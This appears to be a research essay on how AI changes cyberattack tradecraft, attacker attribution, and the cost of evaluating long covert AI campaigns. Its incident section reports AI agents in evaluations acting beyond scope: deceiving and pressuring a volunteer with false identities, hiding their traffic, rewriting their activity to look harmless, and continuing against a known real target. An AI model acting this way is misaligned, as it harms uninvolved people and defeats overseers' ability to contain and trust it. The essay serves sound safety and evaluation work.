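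Other attackers have used AI specifically to avoid detection. Google's May report describes two malware families that Russia-linked hackers deployed against Ukrainian organisations, both padded with harmless AI-written code to disguise their purpose. One contained code comments marking which parts did nothing. Google found several groups experimenting with AI for concealment, but rated the results as "often experimental". Its analysts recognised the disguise in the samples they examined, but it may have worked against security products earlier.

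Espionage groups are interested in agents too. Otto reports that a group linked to China was building an automated attack framework, probably for spying. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, adds that Chinese and North Korean hackers have used AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks. Spreading through networks was rare in Anthropic's sample, which ended in March 2026. The practice may have become more common since then, or Google may see different attackers.

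### The attackers nobody caught

All of these cases involve attackers who were discovered, and good tradecraft prevents discovery. Suppose that 100 groups use AI, 50 careless and 50 careful, and that investigators find 80% of the careless groups and 10% of the careful ones. They would find 40 careless groups and 5 careful ones, so almost nine in ten published cases would involve careless attackers, although only half of all the groups are careless.

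UAT-10147 fits this pattern because its own open server exposed it. Google also found an exposed C2 server while working on its September report, and Acronis could examine all of the Taiwanese operator's infrastructure. These cases don't show that people who use AI are usually bad at operational security.

The finding that agents are noisy is somewhat better supported, because agents were also noisy in the tests by Liu and colleagues, where the researchers could watch every attempt, including the successful ones. However, a skilled group may get quieter behaviour from an agent than a researcher or a criminal in a hurry does.

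Anthropic's sample is also limited to accounts that left enough detail to map, which favours people who used Claude heavily and explained what they were doing. A spy who asked a few narrow questions about keeping access might look like a network administrator and never enter the sample.

Each AI company also sees mainly what happens on its own models. The hackers in Deepwatch's summary used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out the work, so Anthropic could have seen only part of the operation. When attackers run a model on their own hardware, as in the Taiwanese case, no provider sees anything. Attackers have good reason to do their most sensitive work on local models, and those models are improving. The share of attackers who use some AI to move through networks could therefore be well above the 6.5% figure.

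Commercial interests, however, may lead security companies to overstate attackers' use of AI. Google promoted its own AI security products alongside its November findings, and Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Acronis all sell protection against the attacks they describe. This is a reason to be careful with broad statements. For example, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, told ITPro that all threat actors can be assumed to use AI and to have benefited from it. It is not a reason to doubt the recovered files or the confirmed thefts.

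Attackers can use AI without benefiting from it. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two vulnerabilities on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Even a successful AI-assisted attack doesn't by itself show uplift, because the attacker might have succeeded without AI. Anthropic's score includes a judgement of the model's contribution, but this is based on what happened on the account, without a comparison group.

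Talos believes that AI reduces the expertise needed for advanced work after a break-in. The UAT-10147 case plausibly supports this, although the group also relied heavily on known flaws and publicly available hacking tools. The evidence of uplift is better for GTG-1002, because Anthropic could watch the AI carry out work that would otherwise have needed skilled staff. For persistence and covert infrastructure, the most likely benefit to attackers so far is saved labour, but none of the investigators measured how much.

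## Does AI make attackers harder to identify?

AI weakens some of the evidence that investigators use to identify attackers, but the published cases don't show that identification has become harder overall. Several groups that used AI left detailed records of their work, and investigators can still consider who had a reason to attack a given target. Attribution may also not restrain states much, since some have kept hacking after other governments named them.

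### How investigators reach a name

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, reject the common view that investigators either solve an attribution problem or fail to. They describe a gradual reduction of uncertainty, using evidence at three levels:

- **Technical:** how the intrusion worked. Investigators study the code, the servers, the hours of activity and any mistakes.
- **Operational:** what kind of operation it was. Analysts test competing explanations against the technical evidence, the abilities the attack required and the political situation.
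- **Strategic:** who was responsible and why. Senior officials and analysts question the findings, consider motives and decide how to respond.

Conclusions usually become less certain from the first level to the third. A file on an infected computer may show how the intruder got in, but it rarely shows why a government wanted access. Rid and Buchanan therefore want investigators to state their conclusions as probabilities.

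Clues that are weak individually can together identify an attacker precisely. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to connect an intruder's online alias to a man called Chen Ping, and then found his photo albums. Details in a folder called "office" led to the headquarters of a Chinese military unit in Shanghai.

Governments can draw on more than computer evidence. After intrusions at American government agencies came to light in 1998, investigators also used intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings before they blamed Russia. Rid and Buchanan think this range of sources gives capable intelligence services an advantage over even the best private companies.

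### The false trail at the 2018 Olympics

On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Later that month, Talos listed its similarities to malware from North Korea's Lazarus group, two Chinese groups and the creators of NotPetya, a destructive program of 2017. Many of these similarities were weak evidence of who made Olympic Destroyer. For example, 18.5% of its code matched one Chinese group's tool, but that tool was based on a program anyone could download.

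Talos criticised people who had been quick to blame particular groups, and concluded that the available evidence did not allow an unambiguous attribution. On 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) had already raised the possibility of a deliberate false trail.

The strongest clue against North Korea was a hidden record of the tools used to build the program. According to SecurityWeek, the record exactly matched Lazarus malware and nothing else in the security company Kaspersky's database. But Kaspersky's analysts noticed that the developers had used newer tools than the record listed. In Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header*, they concluded that the developers had copied the record from Lazarus malware. They also found another version of the program without the forged record, which the attackers had apparently built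 in a hurry after the main attack. Kaspersky announced its findings on 9 March 2018 in *The Olympic False Flag*.

Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against North Korea, but it didn't show who was responsible. By 25 February, anonymous American intelligence officials had already blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018). They apparently had evidence that the companies studying the malware lacked.

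Britain and the United States did not officially confirm who was responsible until October 2020. In the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), the NCSC assessed "with high confidence" that a specific GRU unit was "almost certainly" responsible, a term that means a probability of at least 95%. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) added a motive, the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag. The department thanked Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter for helping with the investigation.

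The forgers could plant evidence in their malware, but they couldn't control intelligence sources or other companies' records, or hide Russia's obvious grievance. The deception was still dangerous while it lasted, and Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) warned that wrongly blaming North Korea could have led to sanctions or war.

### What AI may take away

Investigators often link intrusions by finding the same code or infrastructure in each, before they know who is behind them. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, expects AI to make this much harder. His example is SilkParasite, a group that spied on governments in Central Asia and used seven families of remote-access malware. Bitdefender, the security company that investigated it, suspects that the group gave AI a single design document and had it write two of the programs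 separately, in different programming languages. A group that can maintain seven sets of tools with little effort is harder to recognise by any one of them.

The case supports Uren's prediction less than it first seems to. Bitdefender linked all seven families to one group, and it had medium confidence that the group was connected to China. The shared design of the two AI-assisted programs gave its analysts an extra clue. But the campaign had been running for nearly a year, according to The Record, and any malware that Bitdefender failed to link would be missing from its report. A controlled experiment would be more informative than a single case. Researchers could ask analysts to sort programs by author, some written with AI help and some without, and compare the number of mistakes.

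Language mistakes in deceptive emails have helped investigators identify attackers, and a model that writes fluently will make fewer such mistakes. The loss to investigators may be modest, because Rid and Buchanan already considered language clues in malware relatively easy to fake.

AI also makes it harder to infer who carried out an attack from the skill it required. Rid and Buchanan illustrate this inference with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It used four or five zero-days, and its developers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and probably real centrifuges for testing. Few governments could have managed this. If only five groups are capable of a hypothetical attack and four of them have no motive, one suspect is left. If AI increases the number of capable groups to 50 and 80% again have no motive, ten suspects are left.

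But AI doesn't supply everything that made Stuxnet distinctive. OpenAI's Astra found and used two zero-days during a test, so a handful of zero-days is now weaker evidence of a state attacker than it was in 2010. Access to a rare type of centrifuge is still strong evidence. An attacker's technical skill should therefore lose the most value as a clue to their identity in attacks on common software, and the least in sabotage of unusual equipment.

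### Models without records

Lee (2026), who works on technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a policy argument in *Dark models* that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop than attacks using Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because Chinese developers don't report criminal misuse. One of Lee's examples is an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, in which up to eight AI agents compromised at least 85 accounts in four days. Dream, the Israeli company that described the attack, couldn't determine which model the agents used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but named no source.

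Lee's concern covers two situations that need different remedies. If an attacker uses a model on a Chinese company's servers, the company may have records that it doesn't share. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that the American government can't cooperate with the developers of leading Chinese models the way it does with American developers. An agreement between governments might help in this situation. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no AI company has any records to share, whatever country the model comes from.

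However, these records are a recent source of evidence. Investigators identified attackers for decades without any AI company's help, and an attacker who switches to a private model mostly returns them to that position. In another of Lee's examples, the U.S. Justice Department in August 2026 seized the web domains of a scanning platform and a relay network belonging to a contractor group that had operated since 2018. The department traced the work to a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army. Lee describes the scanning platform as built by people years before AI agents, so investigators presumably traced it without an AI company's logs.

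The number of attacks may be a bigger problem than the missing logs. Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating routine tasks to AI, according to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). Rid and Buchanan argue that good attribution depends on time and skilled staff, which are both scarce, and that organisations may not fully investigate an intrusion that does no obvious damage. If attacks double and the number of investigators doesn't, investigators will have half as much time for each case on average, and they may not investigate quiet espionage at all.

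### What AI gives investigators

Some AI companies now see part of an intrusion from the attacker's side. For example, Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign through activity on its own models. The law and policy site Just Security notes that some outside researchers doubted how effective the campaign was, but that is a separate question from who ran it.

Attackers who use agents also create records of their own. An agent needs written instructions and often keeps a log, while a human hacker can work from memory. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Hunt.io researchers found 13 servers in Hong Kong containing exploit scripts, victims' source code and operators' logs. The attackers had used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model against governments in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI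 Cyberattacks?* describes another case, in which Gambit Security obtained the instructions and project files that an attacker had given to Claude Code.

Generated code can also contain clues. *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), from the security company TrendAI, describes an exploit that a group called Earth Krahang had improved with AI. The AI-written comments were in Simplified Chinese, which suggested where the operator came from. This is a weak clue by itself, for the same reason as other language clues.

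So far, these records have revealed more about what attackers did than who they were. Hunt.io attributed the activity it discovered to "Chinese actors", and Cisco Talos used UAT-10147's exposed server to identify the group as Chinese-speaking criminals. Anthropic went further with GTG-1002 and named a state. None of these identifications is as precise as CrowdStrike's, which traced the attackers to a particular building.

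More records may still help, because investigators sometimes need only one mistake. If each action has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something important, an intruder who takes 100 actions has about a 1% chance of making such a mistake, and an agent that takes 10,000 actions has about a 63% chance. A more careful agent could bring its chance back down to 1%, but it would need an error rate of one in a million per action.

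AI doesn't change why states spy on particular targets. TrendAI (2026) reports that shared tools are making attribution harder even though states' motives remain stable. Motive is most useful for identifying an attacker when the target is unusual, as with the Central Asian governments that SilkParasite spied on, and much less useful when an automated system attacks every website that has a particular flaw.

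### What attribution is for

A government can't prosecute, sanction or retaliate against an attacker it hasn't identified. The EU, for instance, imposed asset freezes and travel bans on members of the GRU unit behind Olympic Destroyer. Publishing an investigation also helps other organisations defend themselves, even when it doesn't name the attacker. In 2013 Kaspersky exposed two spying operations, MiniDuke and Icefog, without identifying even a suspected country, and Rid and Buchanan report that both then disappeared.

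Many people also hope that attribution deters attacks. If it does, losing it would lead to more of them. Lee's article makes this connection, describing hackers who evade the authorities while attacks increase. The doubling that Bloomberg reported isn't good evidence for it, because groups that save labour with AI can attack more often whether or not anyone identifies them.

The GRU unit's history is a better test, and it is discouraging because the unit kept attacking after the GRU was publicly blamed. Britain blamed the GRU for NotPetya in February 2018, but the unit tried to break into the British Foreign Office in March and a British defence laboratory in April. Britain publicly blamed the GRU for both attempts that October. A year later, the unit attacked web hosting companies in Georgia, defacing many websites and interrupting television broadcasts. One of the six officers the United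 States charged in 2020 already faced American charges over the 2016 elections.

Public exposure can interrupt an operation without ending it. After Mandiant published a report on a Chinese military hacking unit in February 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for almost 160. The operators of another campaign, NetTraveler, moved their servers to Hong Kong and continued. Being named can even help a hacker's career. Hamid Kashfi, a researcher who studies Iranian hacking, told Uren that people in Iran had seen American sanctions as a "stamp of approval" and that some hackers had received rewards.

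These cases don't prove that attribution never deters, because nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against. The GRU also disguised itself as other countries' hackers, so it presumably saw some advantage in avoiding blame.

Attribution probably deters attackers more when they have more to lose. A criminal with a 10% chance of going to prison for five years has an expected sentence of six months. If AI halves the chance that the police identify them, the expected sentence falls to three months. A GRU officer who stays in Russia has an expected sentence close to zero either way. Weaker attribution should therefore encourage criminals within reach of the police more than it encourages state hackers. The main exception is an attack serious enough to provoke military retaliation, which a state might risk only if it expected to remain anonymous.

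### How long will the new evidence last?

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* compares six sources of information about attackers' use of AI, and warns that defenders may lose much of it within a few years:

| Source | What defenders learn from it | Why it may become less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI models | What models can do | Models outgrow the tests |
| Defenders' use of AI to find flaws | What attackers could do with similar tools | Companies publish selectively |
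| Free hacking tools | Which methods anyone can use | Developers may stop releasing them |
| Criminal forums | What criminals buy, sell and discuss | Attackers may move to private channels |
| Investigations after attacks | How attackers used AI in a real case | Agents may leave fewer signs, and most victims don't publish |
| AI companies' logs | Exactly what attackers asked for | Attackers may run their own models |

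The logs are the most detailed source, but attackers can avoid creating them. The essay gives three conditions that would each encourage attackers to leave commercial services: open-weight models become comparably cost-effective, safeguards become too restrictive, or most attacks don't require the best models. The second has already driven at least one attacker away, the Taiwanese operator who turned to local models after commercial ones refused to help. But the attackers Hunt.io described used Claude Code alongside DeepSeek, so some attackers still found commercial models useful in mid-2026.

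The prediction that agents will leave fewer signs has less support. The essay cites Google DeepMind's 2025 study, which tested evasion on only a few short tasks. Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Also, an agent that can avoid setting off an alarm can't necessarily hide that an AI did the work.

Investigators could still attribute an attack to a group from its servers and targets, even if they never learned that the group had used AI. Not knowing about the AI use would be a more serious problem for governments deciding which models need stronger safeguards, because they need to know which model the attackers used and how much it helped.

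The essay recommends public funding for AI-specific forensics, an exchange for threat information, and decoy systems that attract agents and collect information about them. Decoys look especially promising because they don't depend on an AI company's logs, and agents repeatedly interacted with them in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

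## Why is this tradecraft expensive to test?

Computing is one of the cheaper parts of a realistic tradecraft test. Skilled people cost more. The test also needs months of elapsed time and an internet connection that endangers nobody, and both are hard to get even with a large budget.

### Believable networks

An intruder can blend in only if a network has ordinary activity, such as staff logging in, programs updating themselves and backups running overnight. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI moved from adapting public CTF challenges to building its own ranges, with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. Experts have traditionally written such ranges by hand, which *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes as slow and costly.

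Automation has made part of this much less work. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack 239 vulnerable programs one at a time and record what access each attack gave. Other agents then chained compatible programs into small company networks and ran the whole attack to check that it worked. Setting up and initially testing each of 1,840 candidate ranges took 16.2 minutes on average, or about 497 hours of machine time in total. The researchers kept 1,148 ranges, which works out to about 26 minutes per usable range, not counting the earlier attacks on single programs.

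Those 1,148 ranges are less varied than their number suggests. They contain 287 attack routes, each placed in four sizes of network, and every route has three steps. The final check confirms that an attacker can get through, which provides little evidence about whether an intruder could remain undetected for months. Automation has made it easier to build exploitable ranges, but evaluators still have to make them realistic.

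Long tests also need ranges that don't break. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, eight of one model's ten runs on a commercial practice network ended early because of dropped connections or faults in the scaffold and tools. If technical faults ended 1% of the remaining runs each day, about 16% would reach day 180.

### Defenders and their tools

The AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* look cheap, at $1.31 to $63 per one-hour session. The low figure is for one agent controlling every machine on a 30-machine network, and the high figure is for 30 separate agents on the same network. The attacker captured nothing in either case. At those rates, 180 days of round-the-clock cover would cost about $5,700 for the single agent and $272,000 for the 30. Keeping one human analyst on duty for the same period, at an assumed $60 an hour, would cost about $259,000 and take more than four full-time people.

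However, these defenders stopped the attacker by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which a real company would treat as an outage. Its security staff have to find intruders while customers keep using the website, and that constraint helps intruders stay hidden. Requiring the defender to keep services running would make the test fairer and probably more expensive.

There is less public evidence about the cost of licences for commercial security products than about any other cost of testing. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues that log queries and requests for outside data use up a budget, just as the model's own reasoning does, and compares agents at fixed levels of spending. That covers the use of tools, but companies also pay to license them. Researchers can avoid this fee by using free software, and the defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used Wazuh, a free monitoring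 product. But free software may distort the result, because a commercial product can be much harder to evade, as it was in one of Google DeepMind's 2025 tasks.

### Model runs and people

Short runs cost very little. *Cybersecurity AI*, a paper on brief matches between teams of AI agents, reports a total cost of $194.21 for all its experiments, or about $8 a match. Longer attacks are still affordable. The fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost about $9.43 an hour in computing. At that rate, an agent working continuously for 180 days would cost about $41,000, and one that mostly waited would cost far less.

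People's time is the larger expense. When AISI tested its own systems with AI agents, the whole project used under £1,000 of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. But AISI's most experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the noise. One approach, having AI analyse source code, looked easy to set up but took more human time than any other.

Evaluators also need human baselines, or results from people attempting the same task, to judge whether an AI model's score is impressive. Existing baselines are short or small. Participants in the research behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* had eight hours to work on hard CTF tasks, while AISI notes that real attacks can take experts days or weeks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared its defensive agents with five people.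 Three faced one kind of attacker and two faced another, and all had only a dashboard and a simple web form. A six-month baseline would mean employing more than one skilled intruder for six months, since individuals differ.

Testing attribution would also require analysts. An evaluator could give them the traces of 20 intrusions by five operators, some human and some AI, and ask who carried out each one. If two analysts each spent two weeks on every intrusion, the work would take 80 analyst-weeks, more than a year and a half for one person. The analysts would lack the intercepted messages and other secret sources that governments use, so an intelligence service might still identify an operator they could not.

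### What banks pay

European banks already buy tests that come close to a realistic human campaign. Under TIBER-EU, a framework from the European Central Bank (ECB), hired testers imitate a real attacker against a financial firm's live systems. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the security staff do not. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires at least 12 weeks of active testing. Writing the attack plan beforehand takes another two or three weeks, and the reports, a joint replay of the attack and a repair plan can take 18 weeks or more afterwards.

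The best official estimate comes from a 2020 European Commission impact assessment, which reported that respondents to a public consultation put the cost of such tests at €250,000 to €500,000, depending on scope. SureCloud, a company that sells compliance software, gives a figure of £200,000 or more, compared with £10,000 to £50,000 for most ordinary penetration tests. The two estimates are broadly consistent, but the consultation predates the current rules and SureCloud's figure comes from its own website.

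A quoted price may also leave out some of the costs. The *TIBER Short Read*, from the Dutch and German central banks (DNB and Bundesbank), lists four kinds of expense: a firm to research likely attackers, a firm to carry out the attack, the tested bank's own staff time, and the repairs that follow. The ECB says firms normally test only every three years because of the cost and resources involved. EU law now requires certain firms to test at least that often, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025).

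Even 12 weeks is too short to imitate a patient attacker. The ECB says real attackers may have months to prepare and fewer constraints, so the bank can give its testers a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system they haven't managed to reach. If the security staff catch the testers, the control team can propose ways for the test to continue. Both rules help the bank learn as much as possible for its money, but because of them, completing a 12-week test doesn't show that the testers stayed hidden for 12 weeks.

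### Why short runs can't replace long ones

If defenders detect an intruder at a constant daily rate r, the intruder's chance of staying hidden for t days is e^(−rt). At a rate of 0.01, or roughly 1% a day, an intruder has about a 17% chance of staying hidden for 180 days.

An evaluator has to estimate r from test runs. Suppose the runs add up to T days and nobody detects the agent. The true rate might be zero, or the agent might have been lucky. A common way to allow for luck is to find the detection rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of no detections in T days. Setting that probability, exp(−rT), equal to 0.05 gives an r of about 3/T, the 95% upper bound on the daily rate.

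Twenty undetected two-day runs add up to 40 run-days, so the upper bound on the daily detection rate is 3/40, or 0.075. An agent with that detection rate would have about a one in 700,000 chance of staying hidden for 180 days. The real agent may be far better, but 20 undetected runs provide almost no assurance that it would stay hidden for six months.

The same formula gives the number of run-days that an evaluator would need to support a stronger claim:

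| Claim, with 95% confidence | Highest daily rate allowed | Run-days needed with no detection |
|---|---|---|
| At least a 50% chance of lasting 180 days | 0.0039 | about 780 |
| At least a 90% chance of lasting 180 days | 0.00059 | about 5,100 |
| At least a 50% chance of lasting five years | 0.00038 | about 7,900 |

The first requirement is about 780 run-days with no detections, and one detection would raise it to about 1,230. The computing would still be affordable. At the Zero Energy rate, 780 run-days would cost about $177,000, and the cheapest AI defender would add $25,000. Human testers would need to complete ten 12-week bank tests undetected, which would cost €2.5 million to €5 million in total.

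The formula counts only total running time, so the evaluator could avoid the wait by running 780 copies of the agent for one day each, but only if the detection rate is constant. Suppose a company audits its accounts every 30 days and the audit always exposes the intruder. If the one-day runs all fell between audits, every copy could go undetected, yet the agent would have no chance of lasting 180 days.

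Detection rates can rise or fall during a campaign. They may fall after the first few days, because breaking in and setting up access are usually noisier than waiting. In that case, short tests would make long-term stealth look harder than it is. Rates may also rise, for example when another victim publishes a warning or a vendor updates its product. These events happen in real time outside the cyber range, so speeding up the range's clock doesn't reproduce them.

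Differences between victims complicate the estimate further. Suppose half the companies in a group detect intruders at a daily rate of 0.1 and the other half at 0.001. At the average rate of about 0.05, an intruder would have roughly a one in 9,000 chance of lasting 180 days. But an intruder in the poorly defended half would have an 84% chance of lasting that long, so about 42% of all the intrusions would survive. An evaluator who tests against one good defender could therefore badly underestimate how long an agent would last in the average company.

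A long test may also finish too late to be useful. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical. A 180-day test that began with the announcement would end in February 2027.

### Failure is cheaper to show

Early detections are much more informative than early successes. If defenders catch an agent in all 20 two-day runs, the 95% upper bound on its chance of lasting two days is about 14%. The same bound applies to its chance of lasting 180 days under the same conditions, because it would have to last two days first. This holds even if the detection rate changes over time.

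Twenty short runs could therefore provide good evidence that a model is not ready for long covert campaigns, at a small fraction of the cost of showing that it is ready. A developer could start with short runs and pay for longer tests only if the agent survives them.

A failed attempt is weak evidence if the agent refused part of the task, had a poor scaffold or ran out of budget, because a determined attacker might fix all three. *Beyond Success Rate* found that agents did better at offensive CTF tasks when they could use more computing, so a low spending limit can make a capable model look weak. The defenders also have to be realistic. An agent caught by a defender that watches every machine constantly might still go unnoticed at a small company with nobody on duty at night.

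### The containment problem

An agent can build real covert infrastructure only on the open internet. In a test sealed off from the internet, the agent has no outside providers to deal with and no public traffic to hide in, but in an open test it can harm people who never agreed to take part. Several incidents in 2026 showed that this risk is real.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI deliberately ran the tests with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off, to see the models' full capabilities. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to approve it.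 The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Some of this behaviour resembled the tradecraft that no published test measures. Besides inventing identities, an agent used an anonymity network and, after somebody challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside providers and put a server on the public internet, although the setup didn't work. The agents were not especially good at staying hidden. Traffic through the anonymity network set off AISI's alarm, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

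Irregular's tests, by contrast, were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between the two companies left some test machines connected, while the instructions told the models that they had no access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models mostly took these systems for part of the exercise, but one carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. OpenAI reported that one of its models also entered a real website from Irregular's environment, because a fictional target happened to share the site's name.

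Agents misbehaved in about 8% of AISI's runs, compared with one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. The tasks and models differed, AISI counted a wider range of actions, and most of its cases came from one agent's sustained effort, so the gap doesn't measure the danger of open access. But at AISI's rate, an evaluator running 780 one-day tests could expect about 64 runs with unsanctioned actions.

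The evaluators responded with several controls:

- AISI is adding finer limits on network access and monitoring that can block an agent during a run. Staff must now justify internet access each time, and check that the intended solution to each task works.
- Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of a problem. It plans to monitor transcripts more closely and to check the outside companies that it relies on.
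- Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor.
- OpenAI said it would review how it agrees scope, internet access and stopping rules with outside testers.

Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) recounts that AISI's critics thought the models obviously should never have had open internet access. They had a good case for this test, because AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools, and a local copy of the common ones would have met much of that need. The criticism is less convincing as a general rule, because an evaluator can't learn how well an agent obtains and runs real infrastructure without letting the agent try. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access provides against its risks.

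Bank testers face a similar problem and handle it by attacking live systems only with the owner's consent. The control team can suspend the test, and the ECB's clean-up procedures include switching off C2 channels and removing backdoors. An AI evaluator could ask a few hosting companies to let an agent rent servers under supervision. That would not reproduce a network like Volt Typhoon's, which ran through routers whose owners had not consented. It would also be riskier than a bank test, because an agent, unlike a professional tester, may not know where its permission ends. AISI now advises evaluators not to rely on a model's restraint for containment.

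### Cheaper tests and what they lose

AI defenders would save the most money, since they can watch a network for six months at a small fraction of what staff would cost, but they may be a poor substitute for people. An attacker and a defender built on the same model could share blind spots, so the defender might miss activity that would look odd to a human administrator. Scores would also be hard to compare over time, because an attacker that seems to have become worse at hiding may instead have faced a newer defender. Evaluators could keep one older defender as a fixed reference and have human analysts review a sample of the runs.

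Shared ranges would let developers and governments split the cost of building them, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* notes that policy researchers already describe automated ranges as shared infrastructure. The main drawback is that the contents of a shared range would be harder to keep secret. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* threw out one agent's best score on a commercial practice network because the agent had looked up published solutions. Shared services can also shut down. After the company Hack The Box closed a platform for live contests between attackers and defenders, nobody could reproduce the experiments that had used it.

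Component tests would avoid most of the waiting by measuring each skill separately. *CyberPersistBench* already does this for persistence, and Irregular's Atomic Challenges do it for evasion. Another test could check whether analysts can match traces to an operator. A simulated internet with invented hosting companies could safely test some infrastructure skills, though it would lack real fraud checks and a crowd of real users.

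Good component scores don't guarantee a good campaign, however. When Jiang and colleagues tested attacking agents on their ranges, between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that got past the first machine failed to complete the route. Scores on separate tradecraft skills probably predict campaign results even less well, because the skills conflict. Renewing access creates activity that defenders can notice, and reusing a reliable relay gives investigators another link between intrusions. An agent could do well at each skill alone and still handle those conflicts badly.

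Evaluators could also use the leg-up from bank testing and start an agent in the middle of a campaign, with an invented history of several months' access. The agent would have to cope with expiring login details, unfamiliar old footholds and defenders who are growing suspicious. This would test within days how well the agent maintains access, but it could not show whether the same agent would have stayed hidden through the months that the evaluator skipped.

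## Should AI help with these skills count as a hazard?

AI help with maintaining hidden access should count as a hazard, at least for operations that depend on staying hidden for a long time. The case is weaker for quick extortion, and weakest for help that only conceals the attacker's identity. The wording of the thresholds also matters, because one obvious way of adding stealth to today's thresholds would let some dangerous models fall below them.

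Lukošiūtė and Swanda divide risk assessment into three parts: identifying a hazard (here, a concrete way of misusing a model), estimating how often people will misuse it that way, and estimating the consequences. This means a developer can list a skill as a hazard, and so have a reason to test it, while remaining unsure how large the risk is. Stealth is also relevant to estimating how often misuse will happen, since Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt an AI tool more readily if it helps them get past defences.

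### What holds attackers back

By 2022 more than 40 states had publicly set up some kind of military cyber command. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) lists people, tools, infrastructure and a workable organisation as things these commands need besides exploits, which public discussion of their capabilities tends to focus on.

Smeets thinks that commentators exaggerate the importance of zero-days and say too little about infrastructure. Control infrastructure, such as servers and accounts, runs the operation, and attackers generally have to abandon it after a failure. Preparatory infrastructure, such as databases of possible targets and ranges for testing tools, usually survives. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 American presidential election. That is a small sum for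 a government, so AI would probably help more by saving skilled labour than by saving money. A model that could quickly replace lost control infrastructure would make each exposure less of a setback for the attacker, even if it never found a software flaw.

However, a military command also needs linguists, strategists, lawyers and specialists on the target country, and a model that keeps a foothold working doesn't replace them. Better tradecraft wouldn't fix delays caused by how a command is organised. According to an article in War on the Rocks, US Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could contribute to a crisis within hours, because it inherited a structure built for patient intelligence work.

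Criminals need no parliamentary mandate or legal review, so help with tradecraft could remove a larger share of what holds them back than it would for states. They also start with fewer resources than states, which already have deniable networks, according to Lohn (2025) in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*.

In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, Smeets describes an exploit as one step in a longer process in which the intruder still has to remain undetected. He thinks anyone judging AI's effect has to look at every stage.

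Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 article in the journal *International Security*, explains why remaining undetected is so hard. He compares cyber operations with older kinds of subversion, such as planting a spy in a factory. Both work by secretly exploiting a system that belongs to someone else. Discovery usually ends them, because the victim can arrest the spy, or delete the malware and repair the flaw. Attackers therefore face a trade-off between three things they want:

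- **Speed:** how soon the operation produces its effect.
- **Intensity:** how severe the effects are and how many targets they reach.
- **Control:** how far the attacker controls the target system and the effects produced through it.

An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. An attacker who wants larger effects needs access to more systems, and every additional victim might discover the operation. Stuxnet was discovered after it spread, apparently by accident, far beyond the Iranian plant it targeted.

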